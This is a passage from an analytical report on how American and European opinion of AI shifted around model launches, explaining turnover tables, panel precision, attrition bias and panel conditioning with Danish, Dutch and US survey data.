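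Spreading use could also sour opinion if it brings AI into places where people didn't ask for it. Semafor linked the more negative mood that Gallup found in 2026 to AI's arrival in businesses and classrooms. In YouGov's (2026) poll of 6–9 March, 62% of Americans who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, and only 4% expected mostly positive ones. Watching colleagues or pupils rely on AI may worry people more than any product announcement does. But spreading use can't explain the decline by itself, because users are more hopeful than non-users. If use had spread while each group's views stayed the same, national opinion should have improved, but it got worse.

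Fear for jobs explains more of the recent change than of the change in 2023. From December 2022 to August 2023, concern rose by 16 points among Americans aged 65 and over, most of whom are retired, and by 13 points among those under 30. Since then, young adults have become much more pessimistic. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. Park discusses the fear of losing jobs alongside young adults' growing wariness, and Jones finds that support for AI development is also falling faster among younger people. These people are looking for work or have only recently started, so the state of hiring could affect them directly, regardless of model releases.

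The timing of the job forecasts doesn't point to one launch. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, no significant change since September 2025. Gallup's figure had risen by May and Pew's by June. Because the polls used different questions, they can't reliably place the rise between February and May, but none suggests a jump after GPT-5.

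Party politics best explains the shifts in opinion that are hard to attribute to a launch. In Jones's series, Republicans' support for AI development overtook Democrats' in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. He suggests that people may favour a powerful new technology more when their own party is in charge. That would also fit Pew's finding that Republicans grew less concerned after 2023 while Democrats grew more so. Both groups had access to the same products, so the products alone can't explain the split, although the groups may have reacted to them differently. Politics explains the first rise in concern much less well, because Democrats' concern rose from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, while a Democrat was president.

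People now also complain about AI's local effects on water and electricity. When Jones asked people to explain their answers, the odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity grew more than sixfold with each year. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest worry about AI, compared with 21% who named job losses. These complaints follow the building of data centres, which continues between model releases as well as around them.

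### September 2026

Several possible causes of the changes occurred within a few weeks of each other in the autumn of 2026. What any poll can show depends on the order of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event or poll |
|---|---|
| 22–28 June | Pew finds 52% more concerned than excited |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
| 3 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra |
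| September | The researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction |
| 18–21 September | YouGov polls Americans on AI |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models |
| 13 October | Google opens Gemini 4 Argon to subscribers |

YouGov reported that concerns were rising quickly. The September pause can't explain much of that rise, because it began on the third of the poll's four days. Only people who answered on the last two days could have heard of it, and only if the news was out by then. The August pause, GPT-6 Astra and possibly Coxon's resignation all came before the poll, but a single wave isn't enough to work out how much of the rise, if any, each one caused.

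The warnings are a more plausible cause than the model. GPT-6 Astra went first to selected organisations, so on 18 September most Americans could know it only through the news. Coxon's warning and the August pause were about danger, as were the poll's questions on risk. This argument rests only on plausibility, though, and news of a powerful new model could also have worried people. The poll also found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. With the midterm elections six weeks away, some of the rise may have come from the campaign.

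The other autumn polls are weaker evidence of a rise than they look. In September, Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, but showing a change would require an earlier result for the same question. Its March poll found that 80% were at least somewhat concerned about AI in general. Because the two questions differ, comparing the results cannot show a rise or a fall.

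An AP-NORC poll that autumn found 64% saying that AI was advancing too fast, which was within the range of results from before September. A Fox News poll had found 59% in January, and the Pew and YouGov polls compared earlier ranged from 63% to 71% between February and June. Differences in wording could hide a small rise, but these polls show no sign that the events of September changed how people felt about AI's pace.

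A survey that ran every day through September could in principle separate the effect of the launch from that of the pause, because the two were 17 days apart. Jones's survey was due to continue through the autumn, but at 11 respondents a day it would collect only 187 responses in 17 days. A comparison of two such periods has a margin of error of about a third of a point, more than half of the decline over the previous two years. To detect a change of a tenth of a point, he would need at least 120 respondents a day.

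Later launches make the problem worse, because the period after one is also the period before the next. Of the five launches listed for autumn 2026, only GPT-6 Astra has a month on each side with no other launch in it, but the pause that OpenAI began on 20 September falls in the month after it. Claude Fable 5.2 came out 27 days after Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon followed one day after that, and GPT-6.2 Astra a week later.

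## What panels show about individual people

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, reports that some survey totals on AI shifted suddenly between the 2022 and 2023 waves and have hardly moved since. Only a panel can show how many people changed their minds while those totals stayed steady.

### Turnover tables

A turnover table, like the invented one for 100 people earlier, sorts people by their first answer in its rows and by their second answer in its columns. For a yes-or-no question it has four cells:

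| | Yes the second time | No the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Yes the first time | *a* | *b* |
| No the first time | *c* | *d* |

The letters stand for numbers of people, and *n* is their total. The share saying yes was (*a* + *b*)/*n* the first time and (*a* + *c*)/*n* the second time. The net change is the second share minus the first, (*c* − *b*)/*n*, because the people who said yes twice cancel out. The gross change is (*b* + *c*)/*n*. When a question has more than two answers, the gross change includes everyone outside the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

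A Danish study provides real data for such a table, from before and after ChatGPT's launch. *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues, 2025) followed 5,899 adults in the Central Denmark Region. In spring 2022 and again in 2024, participants said whether the benefits of using AI in healthcare outweigh the risks, the two are equal, or the risks outweigh the benefits. They could also answer that they didn't know.

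The share who answered "benefits" fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who answered "risks" doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%. Two fresh samples could have shown that much. The panel also shows that 1,385 people answered "benefits" both times, and the other cells follow from the totals:

| | "Benefits" in 2024 | Another answer in 2024 | Total in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Benefits" in 2022 | 1,385 | 999 | 2,384 |
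| Another answer in 2022 | 659 | 2,856 | 3,515 |
| Total in 2024 | 2,044 | 3,855 | 5,899 |

The net change is (659 − 999)/5,899, a fall of 5.8 points. The gross change is (659 + 999)/5,899, or 28%, so almost five people changed their answer for every one person of net decline. From the totals alone, the gross change could have been anything from 6% to 75%. The true gross change was larger than 28%, because a move from "don't know" to "risks" counts as no change in the table. At least 202 of the 398 people who answered "risks" in 2024 had given a different answer two years earlier.

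### Why asking the same people again narrows the margin

Someone who likes new technology will probably lean towards a favourable answer in both waves. In a panel, subtracting the first answer from the second removes that lean. Comparing fresh samples doesn't, because one may happen to include more such people than the other.

The size of the gain depends on how closely people's two answers agree. Let σ² be the variance of the answers, a measure of how widely they spread, which for a yes-or-no question with share *p* is *p*(1 − *p*). With two fresh samples of *n* people each, the variance of the estimated change is

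σ²/*n* + σ²/*n* = 2σ²/*n*.

In a panel, the estimated change is the average of *n* personal differences. Each personal difference has a variance of σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers. It is 1 if everyone repeats their first answer and 0 if the first answer gives no clue to the second. The variance of the average is therefore

2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*.

For a share near 50%, the margin of error on a change between two fresh samples of 1,100 people is 4.2 points. If the same 1,100 people answer twice and the correlation between their two answers (ρ) is 0.6, the margin is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.4/1,100), or about 2.6 points. A pollster using fresh samples would need 2,750 people in each wave to match that.

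In the Danish table, ρ is 0.41 for the answer "benefits". Before any weighting, the margin on the 5.8-point fall is about 1.3 points, compared with 1.7 for two fresh samples of the same size. The panel was as precise as two fresh samples of about 9,900 people each. But a panel with this ρ that loses more than 41% of its members is less precise than two fresh samples of its original size.

If the share giving an answer stays at *p*, the proportion of people who switch answers between waves is 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between people's answers in the two waves. If half the public says yes in each wave and ρ is 0.6, one person in five has switched. A lower ρ also reduces a panel's advantage in precision over separate samples, so that advantage is smallest for the opinions on which people switch most.

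### Answers that change when opinions don't

People can give two different answers without changing their minds. They may misread the question or click the wrong box, and those with no settled view may pick whatever seems reasonable that day. These slips partly cancel out in a single survey, but in a turnover table each one tends to look like a switch.

Suppose that 40 of 100 people really hold a view, that nobody changes their mind between the waves, and that each person has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer each time. On average, the result would be:

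| | Yes the second time | No the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Yes the first time | 33 | 9 |
| No the first time | 9 | 49 |

The total saying yes is 42 both times, so the measured net change is zero, which is correct. The gross change is 18%, all of it error. In general, if each answer has a probability *e* of being wrong, the false turnover is 2*e*(1 − *e*).

By the same arithmetic, the real gross change is (*G* − *s*)/(1 − 2*s*), where *G* is the observed gross change and *s* is the false turnover. With a 5% chance of error, the Danish figure of 28% would fall to about 23%, and with a 10% chance, to about 16%. Errors also slightly shrink the observed net change, so the real fall in "benefits" would then have been nearer 7 points than 6.

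Two survey waves can't show which error rate is right, but a third can help, because real changes of mind build up over time and mistakes in answering don't. If people's first and third answers differ no more often than their first and second, most of the turnover is probably noise. If answers differ more often as more time passes, people are changing their minds.

Some of the Danish turnover must be noise of this kind. In 2022, 38% of the sample answered "don't know", and in 2024, 39% did, which suggests that many others held their opinions loosely. The questionnaires also differed. The AI question followed different material in each wave, and the 2024 version had two "don't know" options, which the researchers merged.

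### Danish people who tried ChatGPT

After members of a patient panel said that using ChatGPT had changed their views, Isaksen and colleagues wanted to know whether it had changed other people's. In 2024, 1,195 of the 5,899 respondents (20%) had used ChatGPT, but only 155 used it often.

The clearest difference was among people who had been unsure in 2022. By 2024, 29% of those who had since used ChatGPT had moved to "benefits", compared with 14% of those who hadn't. After adjustment for age, sex, education and diabetes, and weighting to match the region's adults, users had 3.2 times the odds of moving to "benefits" instead of staying unsure as non-users (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.4).

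In spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, 62% of the people who later used it were already positive about AI, compared with 35% of everyone else. ChatGPT can't have caused that gap. People who thought well of AI were more likely to try ChatGPT, and whatever made them think well of AI in 2022 may also have made them warm to it later. ChatGPT may therefore not have won over the undecided, though it looks as if it did.

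Comparing only people who gave the same answer in 2022 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the "don't know" group combined people who were following AI but undecided with people who had never heard of it. The 2022 questionnaire skipped the question for the latter and counted them as unsure. Of the people who hadn't used ChatGPT by 2024, 26% had still not heard of it. People who knew so little about the subject were unlikely to try a chatbot and also unlikely to form a favorable opinion of AI in hospitals, and one need not have caused the other.

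Random variation in people's answers has the same effect. A person who generally likes AI may answer "don't know" one day and go back to "benefits" the next time, and this will happen more often in a group where most people like AI. If everyone who was unsure in 2022 had picked a 2024 answer at random from their own group's 2022 answers, 62% of the later users and 35% of the others would have chosen "benefits". That ratio of nearly two to one is close to the real one, even though the calculation assumes no effect of ChatGPT.

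The full counts give a different impression from the figures for the undecided.

| People answering "benefits" | Later ChatGPT users (1,195) | Everyone else (4,704) |
|---|---|---|
| In 2022 | 735 (62%) | 1,649 (35%) |
| Gave up that answer | 215 | 784 |
| Took up that answer | 146 | 513 |
| In 2024 | 666 (56%) | 1,378 (29%) |
| Net change | −5.8 points | −5.8 points |
| Gross change | 30% | 28% |

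The positive share fell by the same amount among ChatGPT users and other respondents. The share answering "risks" rose slightly more among users (from 2.7% to 7.2%) than among the others (from 3.5% to 6.6%). Isaksen and colleagues conclude that using ChatGPT reduced the shift towards scepticism, but these unweighted counts don't show that effect.

Both calculations are correct. The first compares how far the two groups moved and shows no difference. The second compares people who started from the same answer and shows that users ended up more favourable. Statisticians call this conflict Lord's paradox, and the data alone can't show which comparison to trust. The first is the better guide if the gap between the groups in 2022 reflected lasting traits, such as an interest in technology, because the gap would then probably have persisted without ChatGPT. The second is better if people who gave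 the same answer in 2022 were alike in everything that mattered.

People who used ChatGPT probably differed in other ways from people who didn't. Education predicted the move from "don't know" to "benefits" more strongly than ChatGPT use did. The odds of that move were eight times as high for people with more than 15 years of schooling as for those with fewer than 10. The researchers could adjust for education, but not for interest in technology, experience with other AI tools or exposure to news, and they accept that such factors may have biased the results. They also measured ChatGPT use only in 2024, so they can't tell whether people tried it before or after becoming more positive.

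There is better evidence that ChatGPT users were more likely to have an opinion at all. The share of users who didn't know fell from 19% to 17%, while among everyone else it rose from 43% to 45%. Among people who were positive in 2022, users were much less likely than non-users to become unsure. In the unweighted analysis, unsure people who tried ChatGPT also had more than twice the odds of moving to "risks" as those who hadn't, but in the main analysis that difference was small enough to be chance.

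The evidence for the overall fall in optimism is stronger, because it doesn't depend on comparing users with other people. Everyone counted in 2024 was also counted in 2022, so the fall can't be due to new respondents who were more sceptical. It's less certain that the fall holds for Danes in general, because the sample came from a health survey that invited people with diabetes and an equal number without it, and those who took part in both waves were 65 years old on average. Because the waves were two years apart, the study can't link the fall to ChatGPT's launch or to any later one.

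### Dutch opinion during ChatGPT's first year

A Dutch panel study followed people much more closely, but its questions about ChatGPT began only after the launch. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic* (2025), Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues looked for signs of a moral panic, a burst of public alarm in which the news media and their audiences come to treat something new as a threat to society. They surveyed members of a commercial online panel, chosen to match the Dutch population on gender, age, education and region, and asked them about ChatGPT in four waves between January and October 2023.

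| 2023 | Jan–Feb | Mar–Apr | Jul–Aug | Sep–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 1,212 | 1,083 | 910 | 750 |
| Had heard of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Heard of it since the last wave, among those who hadn't before | 56% | 38% | 39% | 28% |
| Effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
| Makes society worse (1) or better (7) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

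Within about two months of the launch, more than half of these people had heard of ChatGPT, and by autumn nearly nine in ten had. The third row can only be produced from a panel, because it follows just the people who hadn't heard of ChatGPT by the previous wave (in the first column, that means everybody). Towards the end, a smaller share of them heard about it between waves, as those who remained were harder to reach. The researchers removed anyone who reported knowing about ChatGPT in one wave and not in a later one, suspecting that some had learned to skip questions by claiming ignorance. That is reasonable, but it means awareness in the table could hardly have fallen.

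Dubèl and colleagues report that people expected a smaller influence on society with each wave and that their views became slightly more positive. But the averages in the table show a different pattern. Expected influence rose between the first two waves and then levelled off, while opinion on whether ChatGPT would make society better or worse dipped in the spring and then returned to its starting level.

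The difference comes from the statistical model, which predicts each answer from the same person's previous answer and from the wave number. For expected influence, the coefficient is 0.51 on the previous answer and about −0.1 on the wave number. Subtracting 0.51 times the previous wave's average from each wave's average leaves roughly 2.71 for the spring (5.17 − 0.51 × 4.83), 2.45 for the summer and 2.51 for the autumn. The remainder is smaller after the spring because expectations jumped early in the year and then stopped rising. The negative coefficient mostly reflects this pattern, and people expected slightly more influence in the autumn than in January. The positive wave-number coefficient for the other question (0.07) similarly reflects the recovery from the spring dip.

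The dip could have two explanations. GPT-4 and the call for a pause in AI development both came in March 2023, during or just before the second wave, and may have worried people. But only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered the question, and that group grew from 56% to 73% of the panel between the two waves. If the newcomers were warier than those who had heard of it first, the average would have fallen without anybody changing their mind. A turnover table of the people who answered both times would separate the two explanations, but averages for each wave can't, even when they come from a panel.

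These results conflict less than they seem to with the sharp rise in concern that Pew's fresh samples found in the United States over much the same months. Pew asked how people felt about AI in daily life, while the Dutch panel members gave a forecast about one product. The Dutch panel was also first surveyed after the launch, so it would have missed any increase in wariness that ChatGPT's arrival caused in December 2022. And the Dutch weren't particularly positive. Their average stayed below the scale's midpoint of 4, on the "worse" side, in all four waves.

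Dubèl and colleagues also used the panel to test whether news coverage shapes opinion, the strongest candidate explanation for the changes of 2023. They collected 2,056 Dutch news articles that mentioned ChatGPT and used a language model to classify each relevant sentence as negative, neutral or positive. They estimated each person's exposure by multiplying how many days a week the person read each outlet by the number and tone of its articles in the four weeks before the survey wave.

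People with more exposure learned about ChatGPT sooner. An estimated 54% of people with high exposure would hear of it between waves, compared with 45% of those with low exposure, after adjusting for education, age and other media use. But the tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on what people thought of ChatGPT. For positive news, the estimated effect was 0.04 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.03, so any effect was probably no larger than about 0.1 standard deviations.

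This counts against the idea that alarming news made people wary, but less than it may seem to. The analysis measured which outlets people usually read, not which articles they saw, and it left out television and social media. The average tone of Dutch articles hardly changed during the year, so the test had little variation to work with. News can also reach non-readers through friends and colleagues at about the same time as it reaches readers. Both groups would then change together, and comparing them would show no effect.

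### Six waves of American AI users

The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, surveyed a panel of Americans six times, every two months from September 2024 to July 2025 (Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*). It chose Americans because Apple was about to release Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers, in the United States first.

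According to IWM's *AI Trends_Wave6*, the questionnaire for the last wave, the participants were volunteers from the website Prolific who already used AI such as ChatGPT, Siri or Alexa, or were open to using it. Everyone else had to leave the survey. The results can therefore show how views develop among users and potential users, but not among the American public.

In each wave, people said whether they saw their favourite AI system more as a tool or more as a social actor (some kind of social being). In *From Tools to Companions*, Luther and Sarigül expected the share choosing "social actor" to rise as the systems became more humanlike, but it fell over the six waves. Their conference abstract gives the direction of this change but not its size. Fresh samples could also have shown the decline, but it might then have come from differences in who was sampled. The panel rules that out, apart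 from the effect of people dropping out.

The same people also became less keen to use AI, with a small upturn towards the end. This is hard to reconcile with the rise in AI use reported in *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025), from 76% of the panel in the first wave to 89% in the sixth. But the panel shrank from 1,007 people to 514, and the number of non-users fell from about 240 to 55. The totals don't show how many non-users started using AI and how many left the panel. The decline in keenness may be partly an effect of recruitment, because people who join a study out of interest in AI start near the top of the scale and have more room to move down than up.

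People who see AI as a social actor also tend to rate it as more intelligent, and people who rate it as more intelligent tend to find it more credible. In a single survey, this could mean that a person who starts to see AI as a social being comes to trust it more, or equally that some kinds of people hold all of these views and others hold none. *Tool or social actor* (Klein and Utz, 2026) tested this with four waves of the panel, which had 618 active users at the start and 485 at the end.

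The study used a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which separates stable differences between people from changes within each person. The model estimates each person's average on each question over all the waves, then how far above or below that average they were in each wave. It then tests whether someone who was above their usual level on one question, such as seeing AI as a social actor, tends to be above their usual level on another question two months later.

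Klein and Utz found the links within each wave, but no support for them over time within individual people. In *Communicative AI as Extended Mind*, Utz also tested whether people who saw AI as a social actor later thought less of their own mental abilities, and found no significant effect. A two-month gap may be too long to catch such effects, and noisy answers make them harder to find. Still, the results are a reason for caution about studies like the Danish one, where the link between using ChatGPT and liking AI also comes from comparing different people.

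Ehrhardt, in *From Creepiness to Delegation*, plans to test whether a fall in a person's trust in AI discourages them from handing decisions to it more than an equal rise encourages them. This test needs a panel because it depends on whether each person's trust rose or fell. The questionnaires also covered the risks and opportunities people saw in AI and what they thought it could do, which are closer to expectations, but the institute's researchers were still analysing much of the data at the start of 2026.

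### Panels that span later releases

The Tübingen panel was running during two launches. Apple released the first part of Apple Intelligence in late October 2024, between the first and second waves. DeepSeek-R1 came out on 20 January 2025, near the end of the third wave (8 to 22 January), so the November wave came before it and the March wave after it. The results published so far treat the year as one trend and don't test for an effect of either launch. The last wave ended in July 2025, three weeks before GPT-5 was released.

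A larger Dutch panel covers more of the recent launches. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on automated decisions and public values, surveys about 4,000 members of the LISS panel, which is run by the research institute Centerdata. *AlgoSoc AI Opinion Monitor* (Votta and de León) lists five waves: March 2024, December 2024, May 2025, December 2025 and May 2026. DeepSeek-R1 came out between the second and third waves, and GPT-5 between the third and fourth. The fifth wave took place shortly before Claude Fable 5. *AlgoSoc Longitudinal Effects panel* (de León, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan for six waves. If they stay about six months apart, the last will take place around December 2026, after all five of the autumn launches.

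AlgoSoc's panel could therefore do for GPT-5 what the Danish study did for ChatGPT, with the advantage of three waves before the launch. Those waves would show whether people were already changing their minds and how much of the change in their answers is noise. This would require data that link each person's answers across waves, not just the totals for each wave that a public dashboard usually shows.

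Other studies have re-interviewed people across these dates but asked about different things. *Longitudinal changes in the perceived impact of societal transitions*, which also uses the LISS panel, covers 4,094 Dutch residents in December 2025 and compares the results with 2024. People felt that digitalisation, which includes AI but also much else, such as online banking, had more impact on their lives than a year earlier. Across the six transitions studied, the perceptions of younger and more educated people changed most. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports an August 2025 follow-up of 114 people who had taken part in an experiment the year before. It covers their general attitudes to AI but focuses on unhealthy use of chatbots.

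The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a randomly chosen standing panel in the United States the same core questions about AI in February–March and June–July 2026, before and after the release of Claude Fable 5. Its report gives the totals for each wave but has no table of how individuals' answers changed. If enough of the same people answered both times, the centre already has the data for the first such American table around a 2026 release.

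## Who drops out, and what repeated questioning does

The Danish turnover table includes only people who answered in both 2022 and 2024. The loss of panel members between waves, called attrition, can distort the measured change even if everyone who stays answers carefully. Answering questions about AI in one wave may also affect what people say in the next, which is another source of error.

### The error from attrition

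Suppose a panel keeps a share *r* of its members. Let *S* be the change in opinion among those who stay and *L* the change among those who leave, which the pollster never sees. The true change for the whole group is *rS* + (1 − *r*)*L*, but the panel shows only *S*. The error is the difference:

*S* − [*rS* + (1 − *r*)*L*] = (1 − *r*)(*S* − *L*)

For example, suppose half the panel members leave. The share expecting AI to reduce jobs rises by 10 points among those who stay and by 4 points among those who leave. The true rise is 7 points, but the remaining panel shows 10, an error of 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3 points.

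Attrition doesn't bias a panel's estimate of change when leavers and stayers change by the same amount, even if their opinions differed from the start. If 30% of leavers and 50% of stayers hold a view, and both shares then rise by five points, the stayers alone show the correct five-point rise, however many people leave. High retention also limits the error. In a panel that keeps 90% of its members, the changes among stayers and leavers would have to differ by 10 points to produce an error of one point.

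The formula assumes that the researcher compares the same people at both dates. A different error arises if the first figure covers everyone who answered the first wave and the second covers only those who remained. Suppose 100 people never change their minds about AI, and 50 of them drop out. If 60% of the stayers and 40% of the leavers like AI, the first wave shows 50% and the last shows 60%, an apparent rise of ten points. The wave-by-wave averages from the Dutch ChatGPT panel and the Tübingen panel of American AI users could contain this error, because each average covers everyone who answered that wave.

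### How many people the panels kept

The table gives retention for panels that asked about AI. The Finnish panel, run by Savolainen, Osma and colleagues and reported in *Social comparison contributes to work exhaustion in the context of workplace AI* (2026), surveyed employed adults about AI and exhaustion at work. It kept 80% of them for the second wave and 70% for the third.

| Panel | Starting group | Still taking part | Share kept |
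|---|---|---|---|
| Danish adults | 12,755 willing to be contacted again | 5,934 answered in both 2022 and 2024 | 47% |
| Dutch adults | 2,216 in the first wave | 1,128 in the fifth | 51% |
| Finnish workers | 2,109 in autumn 2024 | 1,479 in autumn 2025 | 70% |
| American AI users | 1,007 in September 2024 | 514 in July 2025 | 51% |
| Pew's American panel | 30,859 who ever joined | 12,950 active in July 2023 | 42% |

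These shares depend on where the count starts. The Danish researchers drew their volunteers from an earlier health survey that had invited 90,854 people, and the 5,934 are 6.5% of those. In the Netherlands, Dubèl and colleagues had complete, usable data for only 750 people, or 34% of the first wave, after removing people who rushed, gave the same answer to every question or failed attention checks, among others.

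Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* reports that 28% of the panelists who joined in 2014 were still active in July 2023, compared with 47% of those who joined in 2018 and 59% of those who joined in 2022. Not all of the others chose to leave, because about once a year Pew removes people who have missed several surveys in a row.

Most of the people Pew approaches never join. About 11% answered the recruitment surveys, 71% of those invited to the panel agreed to join, 49% of those were still active by Pew's calculation (the raw count gives 42%), and 86% of the members sampled in July 2023 answered. Multiplying these rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%. A low rate leaves a lot of room for error, but it doesn't prove that the results are wrong, since the error also depends on how much the missing people differ from those who answer.

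### What weighting and new recruits can repair

Weighting can correct for attrition when the researcher has recorded the trait that separates leavers from stayers. Suppose a panel starts with 100 older and 100 younger people, and the share worried about AI rises between two waves by 13 points among the older people and 1 point among the younger ones. The true overall rise is 7 points. If 75 older people stay but only 25 younger ones do, the panel shows a rise of 10 points. Counting each remaining older person 1.33 times and each remaining younger person 4 times restores the original balance and gives the correct 7. However, the 100 weighted answers are only about as precise as 75 unweighted ones.

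Weighting fails if people of the same age leave for a reason that also affects their opinion. For example, someone may skip the next questionnaire because they have grown tired of hearing about AI. The survey has a record of their age, education and first answer, but not of this change.

Pew weights its respondents to match the population on many traits, including age, education, party, religion and how often they use the internet. Internet use is probably the most helpful of these for surveys about AI. Pew has no population figure for interest in AI, so it can't weight on that.

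A refreshment sample is a group of new people whom a pollster adds to a panel that has lost members. Pew has recruited new panelists about once a year since 2014, sometimes with extra effort to reach groups that the panel lacks, such as Black adults in 2022. These samples restore the panel's mix and show what the whole population thinks at the later date, so researchers can work out what the people who left would have said.

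Suppose 1,000 people answer the first wave and 40% expect AI to do more harm than good. Of the 1,000, 600 return for the second wave, and among them that share has risen from 42% to 50%. In a refreshment sample of 600 new respondents, it is 45%. If the new sample represents everyone, and if earlier questioning hasn't changed the answers of those who returned, then 37.5% of the 400 who dropped out must now hold the view, since 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 37.5 = 45. In the first wave 37% of them did, so their views barely changed. The true rise is then 5 points, and the 8-point rise among those who returned overstates it by 3. The 37.5% estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 12 points at these sample sizes.

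### Bounds that need no assumption about the leavers

Without a refreshment sample, a researcher can still work out the range of results the missing people could have produced. Suppose 40 of 100 people say yes in the first survey, and 70 of them answer again, with 32 saying yes. The second total for all 100 must lie between 32, if all 30 missing people would say no, and 62, if they would all say yes. The change could be anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 22.

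Bounds are narrower when people can change in only one direction. In the Dutch panel, people who have heard of ChatGPT can't really go back to not having heard of it. Of the 1,212 people in the first wave about ChatGPT, around 983 (81%) had heard of it by the last time they answered. Another 138 or so left the panel before they had heard of it, and the remaining 91 still hadn't in the autumn of 2023. The true share that autumn was between 81% and 93%, depending on how many of those 138 had heard of it by then, so the published figure of 88% of those who remained is a fairly safe estimate for the original group.

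The 5.8-point fall in the Danish share answering "benefits" is much less secure by this standard. For all 12,755 people who had agreed to further contact, the bounds run from a fall of 56 points to a rise of 51, a range too wide to be of much use. To cancel the fall, the share would have to have risen by about 5 points among those who dropped out while falling by 5.8 among those who stayed. That seems unlikely, though not impossible.

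A rise of only 0.4 points among the rest of the 90,854 people invited to the original survey would cancel the fall. Applying the Danish result to everyone invited therefore depends almost entirely on assuming that people who don't answer surveys changed their views much as respondents did.

### Whether people who dislike AI leave first

People who lose interest in AI, or come to dislike it, might be the first to stop answering questions about it. The most direct comparison comes from the Finnish study, in which Savolainen and colleagues asked workers how well they understood AI tools and could use them. In the first wave, people who later left gave the same answers as people who stayed. Average scores on this scale, which runs from 5 to 35, then rose from 16.9 to 17.4 over the year. Because leavers and stayers started out alike, a change in who was answering probably doesn't explain the rise.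 If the leavers' scores stayed the same, though, the rise for the whole group would be 0.4 points instead of 0.5. The scale also measures confidence in using AI, and people can be confident with a tool they dislike.

The Dutch panel makes a second test possible, using whether people had heard of ChatGPT as a rough sign of interest. The published counts imply these losses between waves in 2023:

| Period | Left, among those who hadn't heard of ChatGPT | Left, among those who had |
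|---|---|---|
| Winter to spring | 13% | 9% |
| Spring to summer | 19% | 15% |
| Summer to autumn | 11% | 19% |

People who hadn't heard of ChatGPT dropped out slightly more often than others at first, then clearly less often. The first two differences are small enough to be chance, and overall there is no sign that uninterested people consistently drop out first.

The same study measured general optimism about technology only once, in the spring, so its average could change later only because people dropped out. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average was 3.10 among everyone who answered in the spring and 3.14 among those still taking part in the autumn. Those who dropped out therefore averaged about 3.0, slightly less optimistic than those who stayed, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

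Age is a clearer difference. Savolainen and colleagues describe the people who dropped out as slightly younger, but the average age of respondents rose from 42.6 to 45.5 in a single year. If those who stayed each grew one year older, those who dropped out must have been about six years younger than them on average. *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes* (Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas, 2024) found that people who answered all four yearly waves of an Australian panel were also older than the rest, were more likely to have a degree and used the internet more often.

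Losing young panel members can distort trends in concern about AI because, in Pew's yearly figures, concern rose among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2026 but fell among those aged 50 to 64. Without weighting, a hypothetical panel that kept half of its members under 30 and four-fifths of everyone else would have shown concern falling by nearly one point over those three years, when it hardly changed. That error is small, and weighting by age would remove it.

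Dropout related to AI would be harder to correct. If people who turned against AI stopped answering, the panel would miss part of the growth in wariness, and the real fall in Danish optimism would be larger than 5.8 points. If they were especially keen to answer, the panel would exaggerate that growth. If people dropped out because they lost interest, the panel would lose those with weak opinions and keep those with firm ones, so it would show too few "don't know" answers and too little switching. The Finnish and Dutch evidence doesn't clearly support any of these possibilities, and it covers how familiar people were with AI better than how much they liked it.

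### What repeated questioning does

Panel conditioning is a change in people's answers caused by having answered a survey before. It may lead researchers to see a trend where there is none or misjudge the size of a real one. Warren and Halpern-Manners (2012), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, argue that social scientists should take this old concern more seriously.

Repeated questioning can change people's answers in several ways. After an interview, people may think about the topic, talk about it with friends or notice it in the news, and come back with a firmer opinion. Researchers call this the cognitive stimulus hypothesis. *Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025), a paper in the journal *Sociological Methods & Research*, starts from this hypothesis to examine whether changes in panel data are real or result from repeated interviewing. People may also learn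 how questionnaires work. According to NORC, an American research organisation, experienced panel members get better at spotting questions where a yes leads to more questions, and say no to avoid them. Experience can also improve accuracy, since people who have had time to think about a topic may answer more carefully.

Conditioning could also make opinions look too stable if people repeated what they said last time. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, tested this in a German panel recruited at random. Some people remembered their earlier answers, but after four months most did not. Repetition from memory is therefore a small risk for the Danish panel, whose waves are two years apart, and a larger one for the Tübingen panel, whose waves are two months apart.

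Two kinds of conditioning, with opposite effects, may have biased the Dutch ChatGPT panel. The questionnaire asked whether people had heard of ChatGPT, so anyone who said no in January had read its name by the time they answered again. Dubèl and colleagues accept that the question may have raised awareness. The effect was limited, though, because 62% of those who said no in the winter said no again in the spring. Some of the other 38% may have known the name only from the survey, but many must have heard it elsewhere, since it was often in the news that year.

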